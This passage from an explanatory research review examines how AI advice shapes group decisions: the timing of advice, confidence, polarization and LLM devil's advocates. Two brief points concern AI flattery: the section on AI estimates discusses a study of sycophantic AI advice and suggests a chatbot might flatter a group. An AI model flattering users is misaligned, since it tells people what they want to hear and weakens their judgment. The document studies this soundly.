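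A chatbot posted three important facts in each team's video call, two minutes apart. It began at the start of the 15-minute discussion for about half of the teams and halfway through for the others. Teams that got the facts early produced better rankings. Yan and Gurkan suggest that the chatbot set an example that led members to share their own facts too. *Chatbot Catalysts* (Gurkan and Yan, 2023), which appears to analyse the same 47 teams, reports that teams with early help shared more varied information and did more to combine it.

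Teams with early help also had longer to use the facts. They had all three after 4 minutes, which left 11 minutes for discussion. The other teams received the last one after 11.5 minutes, with 3.5 minutes left. A longer discussion of the same facts might have produced better rankings without any example from the chatbot. The experiment had no teams without a chatbot, so it can't show whether late facts helped.

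Still, the contrast with the INSEAD teams suggests that the type of AI input may matter. Team members may see less reason to keep working on a question once a recommendation has answered it than when they have a fact to connect with what they know. A system could therefore present the relevant facts at the start and hold back its prediction until later, although neither experiment tested that.

### AI ideas before and after a team chooses

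The timing of AI access affected creative work even more clearly in *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 148 teams of three to different schedules of access to a language model during a 40-minute product design task. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes reviewing their proposals. Some teams had the model only during the search, and others only during selection and development.

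Teams with early access and teams with late access each had the model for 15 minutes and sent it about 14 queries. Expert raters scored the early-access teams' proposals 0.62 standard deviations higher. Late-access teams did not do detectably better than teams without AI, and teams with access throughout did no better than teams with early access alone.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a model of how teams screen ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the AI's ideas are no better than the team's. If a team picks the best three of its own four ideas, their quality averages 0.60. If the AI adds 16 ideas before the team chooses, the best three of the 20 average 0.90. If the team first picks three of its own four and then adds two AI ideas without comparing them, the five average 0.56. In this example, early access helps mostly because the team chooses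 from a larger pool, and the unscreened additions account for little of the difference.

Early-access teams entered the selection stage with about 20 distinct ideas and cut them to fewer than three proposals. Late-access teams entered it with about four ideas, like the teams without AI, and then used the model to search again. They spent 29% of their queries in that stage on new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had the model throughout. These late ideas were also more likely to go into the submission almost word for word, and without appearing in the team's chat.

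This looks like the opposite of the INSEAD result, where teams adopted late advice less readily. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A team that predicts one outcome must give up its own answer to accept the AI's, while a design team can add another proposal. Teams may therefore resist late advice that contradicts their decision and scrutinize it too little when it only adds to that decision.

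Part of the effect also depends on how the researchers scored the work. They told teams that scoring would take the number of proposals into account, but the main score was the average quality of the proposals. Late-access teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, and would have outscored them if each proposal had added 0.1 points to a team's score.

### Discussion before or after the chatbot's answer

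Of the studies in this report, only the logic puzzle experiment by Natali and colleagues compares advice before discussion with advice after it in groups whose members all first answered privately. Some groups then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. Others discussed the puzzle for one minute and agreed on an answer, then had one minute to consider the chatbot's.

Groups that saw the advice first scored slightly higher than groups that talked first, at 79% against 75%. The groups that talked first rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers (less automation bias) but also more of its right ones (more conservatism bias). One would expect this if agreeing on an answer makes a group less willing to change it, as it did for the pairs that revised numerical estimates.

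The four-point difference in accuracy is far too small to mean much with at most seven groups. Its margin of error would be about 14 points even if every puzzle counted as an independent observation. The groups that talked first also started lower, so they improved by 25 points, compared with 21 for the others.

The difference in bias is also hard to interpret because Natali and colleagues measured bias from different starting points. They used the agreed answer for groups that talked first, and the members' combined private answers for groups that saw the advice first. A group that saw the advice first could therefore be counted as abandoning an answer its members had never discussed or agreed to, so some of the difference between the two orders may come from the measure.

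Natali and colleagues suspect that early discussion entrenched the group's view and reduced the chatbot's influence. They also point out that groups that talked first had only one minute to consider its answer, while the others had two. Members who disagree with a chatbot need time to read its explanation and work out whether the mistake is the chatbot's or their own. Giving all groups two minutes after the advice would separate the effect of order from the effect of time, but groups that talked first would then spend longer on each puzzle overall.

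### A group of three split against the AI

An invented example shows how order can change a decision even if nobody gets better or worse at judging the advice. Suppose three people have privately answered a yes-or-no question, and two disagree with the AI while one agrees. Anyone who sees that the AI disagrees with them switches to its answer with probability 0.3, whether the AI is right or wrong, and nobody switches away from its answer.

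If the members see the advice before they vote, the AI's answer needs only one more supporter to win. The group rejects it only if both dissenters hold out, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the group adopts the AI's answer 51% of the time.

Now suppose the three vote first, settle on the majority's answer, and then see the advice. If the group as a whole switches with the same probability of 0.3, it adopts the AI's answer only 30% of the time.

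| | Group is right when the AI is right | Group is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members see the advice, then vote | 51% | 49% |
| Group votes, then sees the advice | 30% | 70% |

Let *a* be the share of such split cases in which the AI is right. The group's accuracy is then

advice before the vote: 0.51a + 0.49(1 − a) = 0.49 + 0.02a

advice after the vote: 0.30a + 0.70(1 − a) = 0.70 − 0.40a

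The two orders do equally well when a = 0.5, so showing the advice before the vote is better if the AI is right in more than half of these cases. The break-even point doesn't depend on the 0.3, because earlier advice makes the group follow the AI 21 points more often whether the AI is right or wrong. A group that had become attached to its answer might switch only 15% of the time, which would widen the gap between the two orders but would not move the break-even point.

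The share *a* is usually lower than the AI's overall accuracy, because two out of three people disagreeing with it is some evidence against it. If the AI is right with probability A, each member is right with probability p, and all of them err independently, then

a / (1 − a) = [A / (1 − A)] × [(1 − p) / p]

So *a* is above one half exactly when the AI is more accurate than a single member. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and members who are right 60% of the time, *a* is 73%. Groups that see the advice first are then right in 50% of the split cases, and groups that vote first in 41%. Such splits make up about a third of all cases, so groups that see the advice first have an overall advantage of about three percentage points.

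If all three members disagree with the AI, however, early advice makes the group follow it less. The AI's answer wins an ordinary vote only if at least two members switch, which happens 22% of the time, while a group that had already voted would switch 30% of the time under the same assumption. The difference is partly an artefact of that assumption, since a unanimous group would probably be more confident than a divided one and less willing to switch.

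The example also assumes that people can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose instead that members switch 40% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong. Groups that see the advice before voting are then right in 64% of split cases, whether the AI is right or not. If groups that vote first switch at the same two rates, early advice gives better results whenever the AI is right in more than 40% of split cases. But if discussion makes groups better at judging the advice, so that they switch 50% of the time when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, early advice is better only if the AI is right in more than 65% of split cases. The case for late advice therefore depends on whether reasoning first makes people better at judging the advice or only less willing to change their minds.

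### People who decide before seeing the advice

Most research on the order of these steps concerns individuals. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such designs began in fields like medicine and aviation, with checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied them to AI advice in a 2021 paper and found that they reduced overreliance, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

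A year later, however, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues reported that veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less, whether or not it was right.

Later results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. A group might make up for this if at least one member likes to argue about the case.

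Two other papers also found that later advice has less influence. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* talk to each other and predicted whether they would cooperate. An algorithm flagged some videos, and participants relied significantly more on flags shown before the video than on flags shown after it. Algorithms predicted much better than people on this task, so the greater reliance should have helped. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed readers most when they came first and were negative. When readers had already seen the reviews, the summary often had no effect. Opinions about products have no correct answer, so this result is about influence and not overreliance.

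Experiments with physicians come closest to showing whether late advice improves judgment. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and Tan asked physicians to think aloud as they diagnosed cases. Some saw the AI's advice together with the clinical information, some saw it after making a first diagnosis, and some had no AI. Physicians without AI did worst. Those who diagnosed first did best. They processed the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasons, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

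Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no advantage to answering before consulting AI in a randomized trial with 70 US physicians. Physicians who used a customized version of GPT-4 from the start scored 85% on diagnostic cases, while those who first wrote down their own answers scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

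The quality of the AI may explain the conflict. The physicians in the trial scored 75% before consulting the AI, which scored 87% alone. People gain by following an assistant that much better than they are, and careful physicians had fewer bad suggestions to catch. This would fit the example of the split group, in which early advice works better when the AI is usually right in a disagreement. The physicians who answered first still gained a lot from the AI. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

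In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that the answers had influenced its analysis. Deciding first can protect people from the AI's influence, but sharing their answers with the AI can bias its answer. A group that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the system record its answer before anyone types in the group's view.

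### Advice only when there is disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, describe two ways to show people advice on only some cases. A person can ask for the advice when she wants it, or the system can show it only when it contradicts the decision she has already made.

In their first experiment, 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. They saw the AI's answer automatically on half of the pairs and could ask for it on the others. They asked on only about 27% of those pairs, and overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, participants did slightly worse if they had to ask, because they often didn't. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but the difference wasn't significant.

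People agreed with the advice more when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Each participant saw only six pairs with a wrong AI answer in each arrangement, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a change in overreliance.

People may also pay more attention to advice that appears less often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants responded much more strongly to an algorithm's risk assessments when they received them for only some predictions than for all. This was true even when the predictions that came with advice were chosen at random, so the effect didn't require the algorithm to be good at choosing when to advise.

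For a group, the most natural rule is to reveal the AI's answer only when the members disagree. No published experiment appears to have tested this on groups that talk, but the invented group gives some idea of its effect. Three members who are each right 60% of the time, and who err independently, all agree in 28% of cases, and the AI's answer would stay hidden in those. An AI that is right 80% of the time would contradict the unanimous group in about a third of them, and it would be right in 54% of those disputes. On these assumptions, hiding the answer lowers the group's overall accuracy by less than one point compared with following the AI in every such dispute.

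The loss is larger when members share a mistake. If all three have read the same misleading sentence in a file, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A different source of judgment would be most useful then, but under this rule the group doesn't get one. The group also consults the AI when members most want to end an argument, which is why some groups in the recidivism chats used COMPAS as a tiebreaker. A group that adopts this rule would need to treat the AI's answer as a reason to look at the case again, or the AI will end up making its hardest decisions.

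Another version shows the advice only when it contradicts the answer that a person or group has already given. This catches shared mistakes, but it makes the AI look less accurate than it is. Suppose that a person is right on 80% of face pairs, the AI is right on 92.5%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, and the AI is wrong on 24% of those, compared with 7.5% of all pairs. The person may therefore come to trust the AI too little. Anyone who knows the rule can also infer from the absence of advice that the AI agrees.

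### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They developed the Delphi method to collect forecasts from experts without letting the most senior or talkative ones dominate. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. The facilitator repeats this for several rounds, usually until the answers stop changing much.

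The method keeps members' private answers, which are lost when advice is given immediately. It also removes much of the normative pressure to conform, since nobody knows who has changed their mind. However, members can't show each other directly why an answer must be right, and on logic puzzles groups seem to gain most from that kind of exchange.

An AI's advice could be included in a Delphi process as one more anonymous answer in the first summary. Members would then judge it by its reasons, without knowing that it came from a machine. A court, however, would probably have to disclose the source. A panel with many cases a day couldn't run several rounds on each, but it could run one, in which members write down their answers, read the anonymous summary with the AI's answer included, and then talk.

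## Whether discussion inflates confidence and pushes groups to extremes

People usually feel surer of their answer after discussing a case. The extra confidence is justified if the discussion also made them more likely to be right, for example because one of them noticed a fact the others had missed, but not if they only heard their own view repeated. This matters when a group has AI advice, because all its members may have taken their view from the same prediction, and a group that is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look at the case again.

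### Confidence in the recidivism experiment

In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in each final prediction from 1 to 5, with group members rating separately. Groups were slightly more confident than individuals in both their correct and incorrect predictions, but neither difference was significant.

Individuals were much less confident when they departed from COMPAS's prediction than when they followed it, while groups showed no similar drop. The researchers saw this in a chart and did not test it. They did compare the confidence of groups and individuals in four situations: following right advice, following wrong advice, rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Only the last difference was significant, with group members averaging 4.09 and individuals 3.81 (p = 0.047 after correction for four tests).

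Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups may be better calibrated than individuals when they reject the AI's advice, since groups were more confident in correct rejections. But groups may also be more confident whenever they reject the advice, whether they are right or wrong. The lack of a significant difference in mistaken rejections doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show that groups and individuals were equally confident there. To support better calibration, the researchers would have had to show that groups' extra confidence was larger in correct rejections than in mistaken ones, and they report no such test.

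Combining their published rates of overreliance and underreliance with COMPAS's accuracy of 56.7% gives the share of correct decisions in each case, which is a rough check on whether the confidence was justified.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right when they followed COMPAS | 61% | 59% |
| Right when they departed from it | 49% | 50% |
| Confidence when they departed from it | Much lower | No similar drop |

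Individuals were right only half the time when they departed from COMPAS, so they had good reason to be less confident in those cases. Groups had the same reason, but their confidence did not fall in the same way. This suggests that groups were bolder, not better calibrated.

Groups may also have seemed more confident because they rejected the advice less often. They rejected 32% of wrong predictions, compared with 47% for individuals. If groups accepted COMPAS's prediction whenever their objections were weak, only the firm rejections would remain, and their average confidence would be higher even if nobody had become more confident. Dropping the least confident third of the individuals' rejections would raise the average of the rest by up to half a point, more than the 0.28-point gap between groups and individuals. This explanation would fit the researchers' conjecture that groups reject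 the advice when one member firmly disagrees with it.

The significant result is also fragile. Based on the published rates, individuals correctly rejected COMPAS about 114 times and groups about 76 times. If teammates gave identical ratings after their discussion, and each group decision were therefore counted only once, the adjusted p-value would be about 0.12.

### What agreement is worth when members share a source

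People become more confident when they learn that others agree with them. This is sensible if the others reached their answers separately. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and all three are wrong with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. When they agree, they are therefore right

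0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) = 77% of the time.

Now suppose all three copied their answer from one source that is right 60% of the time. They always agree, but they are still right only 60% of the time. Members who treat their answers as independent will be overconfident by 17 points.

Real groups with AI advice are probably somewhere in between. The next table assumes that each member sometimes copies an AI that is right 60% of the time and otherwise judges the case alone, also with 60% accuracy.

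| How often each member copies the AI | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree | Worth in independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28% | 77% | 3 |
| Half the time | 46% | 69% | 2 |
| 80% of the time | 74% | 63% | 1.3 |
| Always | 100% | 60% | 1 |

The more the members copy, the more often they agree and the less their agreement means. The last column uses a formula from *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining the answers of many problem-solvers:

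effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between any two of their votes, which in this example is the square of the probability that each voter copies. At a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to only about ten independent voters, so adding voters does little to make up for a common source.

People who copy a better AI are right more often, but their agreement still adds no evidence that the answer is correct. Three people who copy an AI that is right 80% of the time are right 80% of the time. Three people who are each that accurate independently are right 98% of the time when they all agree. So a group might be right to follow a good AI and still be far too confident in the result.

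An AI must also be more accurate to help a group that shares its advice than to help one person. An AI that is right 62% of the time would help a person who is right 60% of the time. But the majority vote of three such people deciding independently is right 65% of the time, so they would do worse if they all copied the AI. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes the general trade-off as a race between individual accuracy and the diversity of people's predictions. A shared decision aid can make every member more accurate and still make the group less accurate if it makes their predictions too similar.

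Human forecasters who shared information also shared more errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events, some of them in teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. Pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, and trios 1.21 times as often. Forecasters who shared only the same training had no more errors in common than those with different training. The organizers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so something else about the teams might explain part of the difference.

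AI advice may spread errors in the same way even when nobody sees a colleague's answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calls AI-assisted forecasting a new form of social influence, because many people privately consult one authoritative source. Three members who each asked the same chatbot before a meeting could arrive with the same opinion and take their agreement as confirmation. Members of the recidivism groups could at least see that they all had the same COMPAS prediction, though a member who had also read the file may not know how much of her view came from the prediction.

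### Discussion that raises confidence but not accuracy

Even without a shared adviser, discussion can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, reported three studies in which people talked with others and then made their final decisions alone. In sports predictions, interaction made participants more confident but did not improve their accuracy, their calibration, or their ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

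Heath and Gonzalez asked whether people use discussion to collect information. If they do, people who hear evidence against their choice should change it or at least become less sure of it. Few participants did either when they discussed dilemmas about how much risk to take. Even those whose partners all disagreed with them often kept both their choice and their confidence.

The researchers therefore proposed that people use discussion mostly to construct a rationale. In their view, people have to find reasons for a choice to explain it to others, and finding those reasons makes them more confident. Their third study gave preliminary support to this idea, as people who built a case for their position without talking to anyone also became more confident.

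This might explain why the recidivism groups did not lose confidence when they went against COMPAS's prediction. A member who wanted to overrule it usually had to give the others a reason, while a person working alone did not. Neither Chiang and colleagues nor Heath and Gonzalez tested this explanation with AI advice.

Other experiments found that discussion did improve accuracy. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the height of the tallest building, first alone and then after talking with others online. Participants gave both estimates privately, so they did not have to agree, and the second estimates were more accurate. Perhaps discussion helped because someone may remember a fact about tall buildings, whereas nobody can know the result of tomorrow's match or whether a defendant will reoffend.

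### Pairs that gain by sharing confidence

Confidence can also be useful information. If two people disagree and one is much surer, the pair should probably choose her answer, provided that people are surer when they are right.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied joint decisions using a visual task. Two people watched two brief displays of striped patches, and one patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person chose the display they thought contained it, and if they disagreed they talked until they reached a joint decision. From many trials, the researchers calculated how sensitive each person and each pair was to small differences in contrast.

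They compared four models of what the partners communicate. In one, partners share only their choices and settle disagreements as if by tossing a coin. In another, they learn from feedback who is better and follow that person. A third has them share their full visual impressions and how reliable those are. The model that fitted the results assumes that they share how confident they are on each trial. It predicts that

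pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the two people. Two equally sensitive people should be 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. If one has half the sensitivity of the other, the pair should be only 1.06 times as sensitive as its better member. If one has 30% of the other's sensitivity, the pair should do worse than the better member, at 0.92. The break-even point is √2 − 1, or about 41%.

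The pairs behaved much as the model predicted. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similarly sensitive people beat their better member. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, and the pairs' advantage disappeared. When the noise left one partner less than about 40% as sensitive as the other, most pairs did worse than the better partner, probably because people judge how sure they are against their own usual experience. A person with a noisy view feels sure about as often as one with a clear view, so the pair gives the less sensitive partner too much weight.

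Two more experiments tested whether the gain depends on discussion or feedback. Pairs whose members could see each other's choices but not talk did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs that talked but never learned the right answer still gained.

The recidivism groups also talked and got no feedback on the formal cases, but the partners in the visual task had two separate impressions to combine, which made their confidence informative. AI advice can make confidence less informative. In the experiment with individuals in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence while their accuracy stayed the same, which worsened most people's calibration. If three group members each become surer because an AI gave its prediction 95% confidence, and then take one another's confidence as further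 support, they are in effect counting the AI's confidence three times. This is a prediction about groups, since the participants in that experiment decided alone.

### Errors that most people make

Sharing confidence also fails on questions that mislead most people. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never met and used the more confident person's answer to each question. This gave better answers than the better member of the pair, so the gain did not require discussion, but it gave worse answers on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat argues that people are confident when the clues that come to mind all favor the same answer, and that people with similar experience think of similar clues. Confidence therefore reflects how many others would choose the same answer, which is useful only when the majority is right.

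Discussion lets a partner raise doubts, but it can also reinforce errors. In Koriat's (2015) *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, 80 students in pairs judged which of two irregular lines was longer. In earlier research, people had been right 78% of the time on half of the items and 24% on the other half. Discussion made pairs more accurate on the items most people get right, less accurate on the items most people get wrong, and more confident in their mistakes. It changed accuracy more than simply following the more confident partner did. Koriat found much the same with true-or-false questions about geography.

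When an answer can be proved, one member who sees it can persuade a confident majority, as the selection task shows. People can't prove their answers this way when they judge a line by eye or predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Workers in the recidivism pilot were right less than half the time, so most people must have been wrong on some of the profiles, and groups without AI would probably have become more confident in those errors. An AI could help if it predicted those cases correctly, but if it made the same mistake as most people, it would give the group another reason to be confident in the wrong answer.

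### How discussion pushes groups to extremes

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to push group members further in the direction they already leaned. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French secondary-school students rate statements about Charles de Gaulle, whom they mostly liked, and about Americans, whom they mostly did not. The students then discussed the statements, agreed on group ratings and rated the statements again in private. They had become more favourable to de Gaulle and more hostile to Americans. Because the final ratings were private, public agreement alone can't explain the change.

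*The Empty Chair* (2025) recounts a Colorado experiment by Cass Sunstein and colleagues in which, after discussing three political issues, liberal participants moved further left and conservative participants moved further right.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion pushes groups to extremes. According to persuasive arguments theory, people who lean to one side know more arguments for that side than against it, so most of the new arguments they hear from each other point the same way. If a member knows two reasons for thinking that a defendant will reoffend and hears three more, she should become surer. According to social comparison theory, people want others to see them as holding the right view at least as firmly as the rest of the group. A member who thought she was unusually strict finds that the others are just as strict, and becomes even stricter to keep her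 place in the group. If this theory is right, learning where the others stand should be enough to move her, even if she doesn't hear their arguments. Daniel Isenberg, who reviewed the experiments in 1986, concluded that both processes occur and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

Heath and Gonzalez doubted the persuasive arguments account because their participants responded so little to what they heard. They also questioned whether earlier experiments had found "shifts" or "polarization". If people mainly become more confident, they may mark a more extreme point on a scale without having changed their view much.

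In a recent experiment, how much discussion pushed people to extremes depended on the make-up of the group. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 391 groups of three discuss one of three disputed US policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. They measured how far each person's view was from neutral on a scale from 0 to 3. In groups whose members were all on the same side, this distance rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion. In groups with members on both sides, it barely changed, from 1.92 to 1.96.

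The researchers did this analysis after the fact and had not randomly assigned groups to be one-sided. They aimed for mixed groups and allowed one-sided ones when too few people with opposing views were available. More than half of the groups discussing public broadcasting were one-sided, compared with about a sixth of those discussing facial recognition and none of those discussing work requirements for Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. So the topic may account for some of the difference, although the difference was still 0.23 points after the researchers adjusted for topic and people's earlier views.

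Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes alone writing down and examining their opinion, while others watched an unrelated video. The first group then held slightly more extreme views, by 0.13 points (p = 0.041, not corrected for multiple tests). This resembles the third study by Heath and Gonzalez, except that these participants' certainty did not rise significantly. The difference in extremity was gone by the end of the discussion.

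### An AI estimate on the side the group already leans to

A limited search found no experiment that measured polarization in human groups whose members all received the same AI advice, so what follows is prediction.

Both theories suggest that AI advice would increase polarization when it agrees with the group's existing view. Under persuasive arguments theory, the AI's estimate gives members another argument for that view, and some members of the recidivism groups used COMPAS this way. Under social comparison theory, members who learn that the AI's estimate supports a strict view may feel freer to take a stricter one.

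An AI estimate on the same side as a group's view can also restrain the group if it is less extreme than that view. Suppose three parole board members put the risk that a prisoner will reoffend at 65%, 70% and 75%, and each then moves 30% of the way towards an AI estimate.

| AI estimate | Members' estimates afterwards | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70% | 10 points |
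| 60% | 63.5%, 67%, 70.5% | 67% | 7 points |
| 90% | 72.5%, 76%, 79.5% | 76% | 7 points |

Both AI estimates are on the group's side of 50%, but the lower one makes the members more moderate. Both also bring the members' views closer together before discussion. If discussion polarizes people most when they already agree, as the results of Li and colleagues suggest, the group that saw 60% might still become more extreme afterwards. This is less likely if the members keep the number in view. In the recidivism experiment, participants saw only whether COMPAS predicted reoffending, so a score of 5 looked the same as a score of 10. A label like this can't make a group more moderate when its members already lean the same way.

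A group can be right to become more extreme. If three people start from even odds and each has separate evidence that points to a 70% risk, together they should estimate about 93%, because the odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. If all three had read the same file, they should stay near 70%. An AI estimate justifies a more extreme view only to the extent that it adds information the members did not already have, and a score based largely on the criminal record in front of them may add little.

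The closest evidence about AI advice comes from individuals. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave AI advice to 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which few predictions in a survey of experts had anticipated. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. AI advice might moderate a group's views in the same way, or discussion might return members to their initial leanings. A chatbot that has seen a group's opinion might also flatter the group, which a risk score such as COMPAS cannot do.

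In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a chatbot asked people questions about their views before the discussion and gave no recommendation. One-sided groups that used it also became more extreme. The increase was 0.24 points, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 in the other one-sided groups, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Simulated groups may not be a reliable substitute for the missing experiment. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce group polarization with language models playing the members. Instructing the models to express their values raised the amount of discussion to two and a half times the baseline, but the ratings stayed near the middle. An experiment with people would need to record each member's estimate as a percentage before the advice, after the advice and after the discussion.

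## AI systems that speak in the discussion

COMPAS gave each recidivism group only one prediction per case. A language model can take part in the discussion by arguing with members, repeating a point that someone ignored, or asking a quiet member what she thinks. This could help a group catch bad advice, since members would always hear at least one objection, but it also gives the AI more ways to influence the decision. Researchers have tried models as critics, teammates and moderators. So far the models have changed how discussions feel, and what people say in them, much more than how often groups are right.

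### Four devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is a participant, human or AI, whose task is to argue against the prevailing answer. In research without AI, devil's advocates have improved group decisions. But people who only play the part tend to argue less convincingly than people who really disagree. They may also worry that the group will stop accepting them, a risk that doesn't apply to a language model.

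In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, a follow-up to the recidivism experiment, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could play devil's advocate. Groups again predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, this time with advice from a tool called RiskComp. The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing all Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. On test data, it predicted correctly for 66% of defendants overall, but for only 48% of those in the excluded group.

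RiskComp did even worse on the profiles in the experiment, where it was right on 62.5% of the familiar kinds and 37.5% of the unfamiliar kind. Each group judged six familiar cases and two unfamiliar ones, so RiskComp was right about 56% of the time on average. During practice, participants saw it get six of eight cases right, but none of the eight was of the unfamiliar kind, so they could not discover this weakness for themselves.

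Groups started with three members, and 350 people in 120 groups finished. For each case, every member recorded an independent judgment, saw RiskComp's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and then gave a final answer. The majority's answer became the group's decision, so groups of three could finish a case without unanimous agreement, unlike the groups in the earlier experiment.

Some groups had only each other to talk to. The others had one of four devil's advocates, all of them running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

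| Devil's advocate | What it opposed | When it wrote | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 24 |
| One-off, against the AI | RiskComp's prediction | Three short objections at the start | 28 |
| Interactive, against the AI | RiskComp's prediction | Throughout the discussion | 28 |
| One-off, against the majority | The answer most members gave at first | Three short objections at the start | 23 |
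| Interactive, against the majority | The answer most members gave at first | Throughout the discussion | 17 |

In the interactive versions, the model first classified each message as analysis of the case, a question or something else. If the message was analysis, the model checked whether the writer supported the position the model had to oppose. It replied only if the writer did, with a sentence or two challenging the reasoning. The advocate that opposed RiskComp therefore did not reply to members who already disagreed with RiskComp.

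### What the objections changed

Only the interactive advocate against the AI made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate (p = 0.047), which in this study also means more appropriate reliance. Chiang and colleagues report a gain of 0.135 standard deviations. A right-or-wrong score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the gain was at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case out of eight. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points. The researchers compared four designs with the control groups, and correcting for four tests would raise the p-value to about 0.19.

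It is unclear how the groups improved. None of the advocates significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions. The one-off advocate against the AI seemed to make groups follow right predictions slightly more often (p = 0.062), which is surprising because it argued against those predictions. Perhaps members answered its objections easily and became more confident that RiskComp was right.

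The advocates that opposed the majority had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 could not argue an unpopular view persuasively, or that challenging members' own opinions discouraged them from talking. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed the AI. Only 17 groups had that advocate, and the researchers did not record why people left the experiment, so members who disliked the advocate may have been more likely to quit.

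The evidence that the target matters is weaker than these results suggest, because a direct comparison of the two targets fell short of significance (p = 0.064). The two kinds of advocate also did the same thing much of the time, since both argued against the shared answer when most members first agreed with RiskComp. They differed only when most members first disagreed with RiskComp. The advocate against the majority then argued for RiskComp's answer, and the advocate against the AI argued for the majority's. Any difference in their effects had to come from this smaller set of cases, where it would be hard to detect.

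### A critic that objects to every prediction

An advocate that always opposes the AI argues against its correct predictions as well as its wrong ones. By the same break-even calculation as for the recidivism groups, the advocate is worth having only if it reduces overreliance enough to make up for the correct advice it leads the group to reject. This is harder to achieve when the AI is more accurate.

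| AI is right on | Points by which overreliance must fall for each point that underreliance rises |
|---|---|
| 37.5% of cases | 0.6 |
| 56% of cases | 1.3 |
| 66% of cases | 1.9 |
| 80% of cases | 4 |
| 95% of cases | 19 |

When a tool is right 95% of the time, an advocate that always opposes it must be extremely good at exposing errors to help. On the unfamiliar cases, groups using RiskComp would have gained even if the advocate had made them reject right and wrong predictions equally often. Yet the improvement appeared mainly on the familiar cases (p = 0.069), and the researchers found no reliable fall in overreliance on the unfamiliar ones. Each group judged only two unfamiliar cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall.

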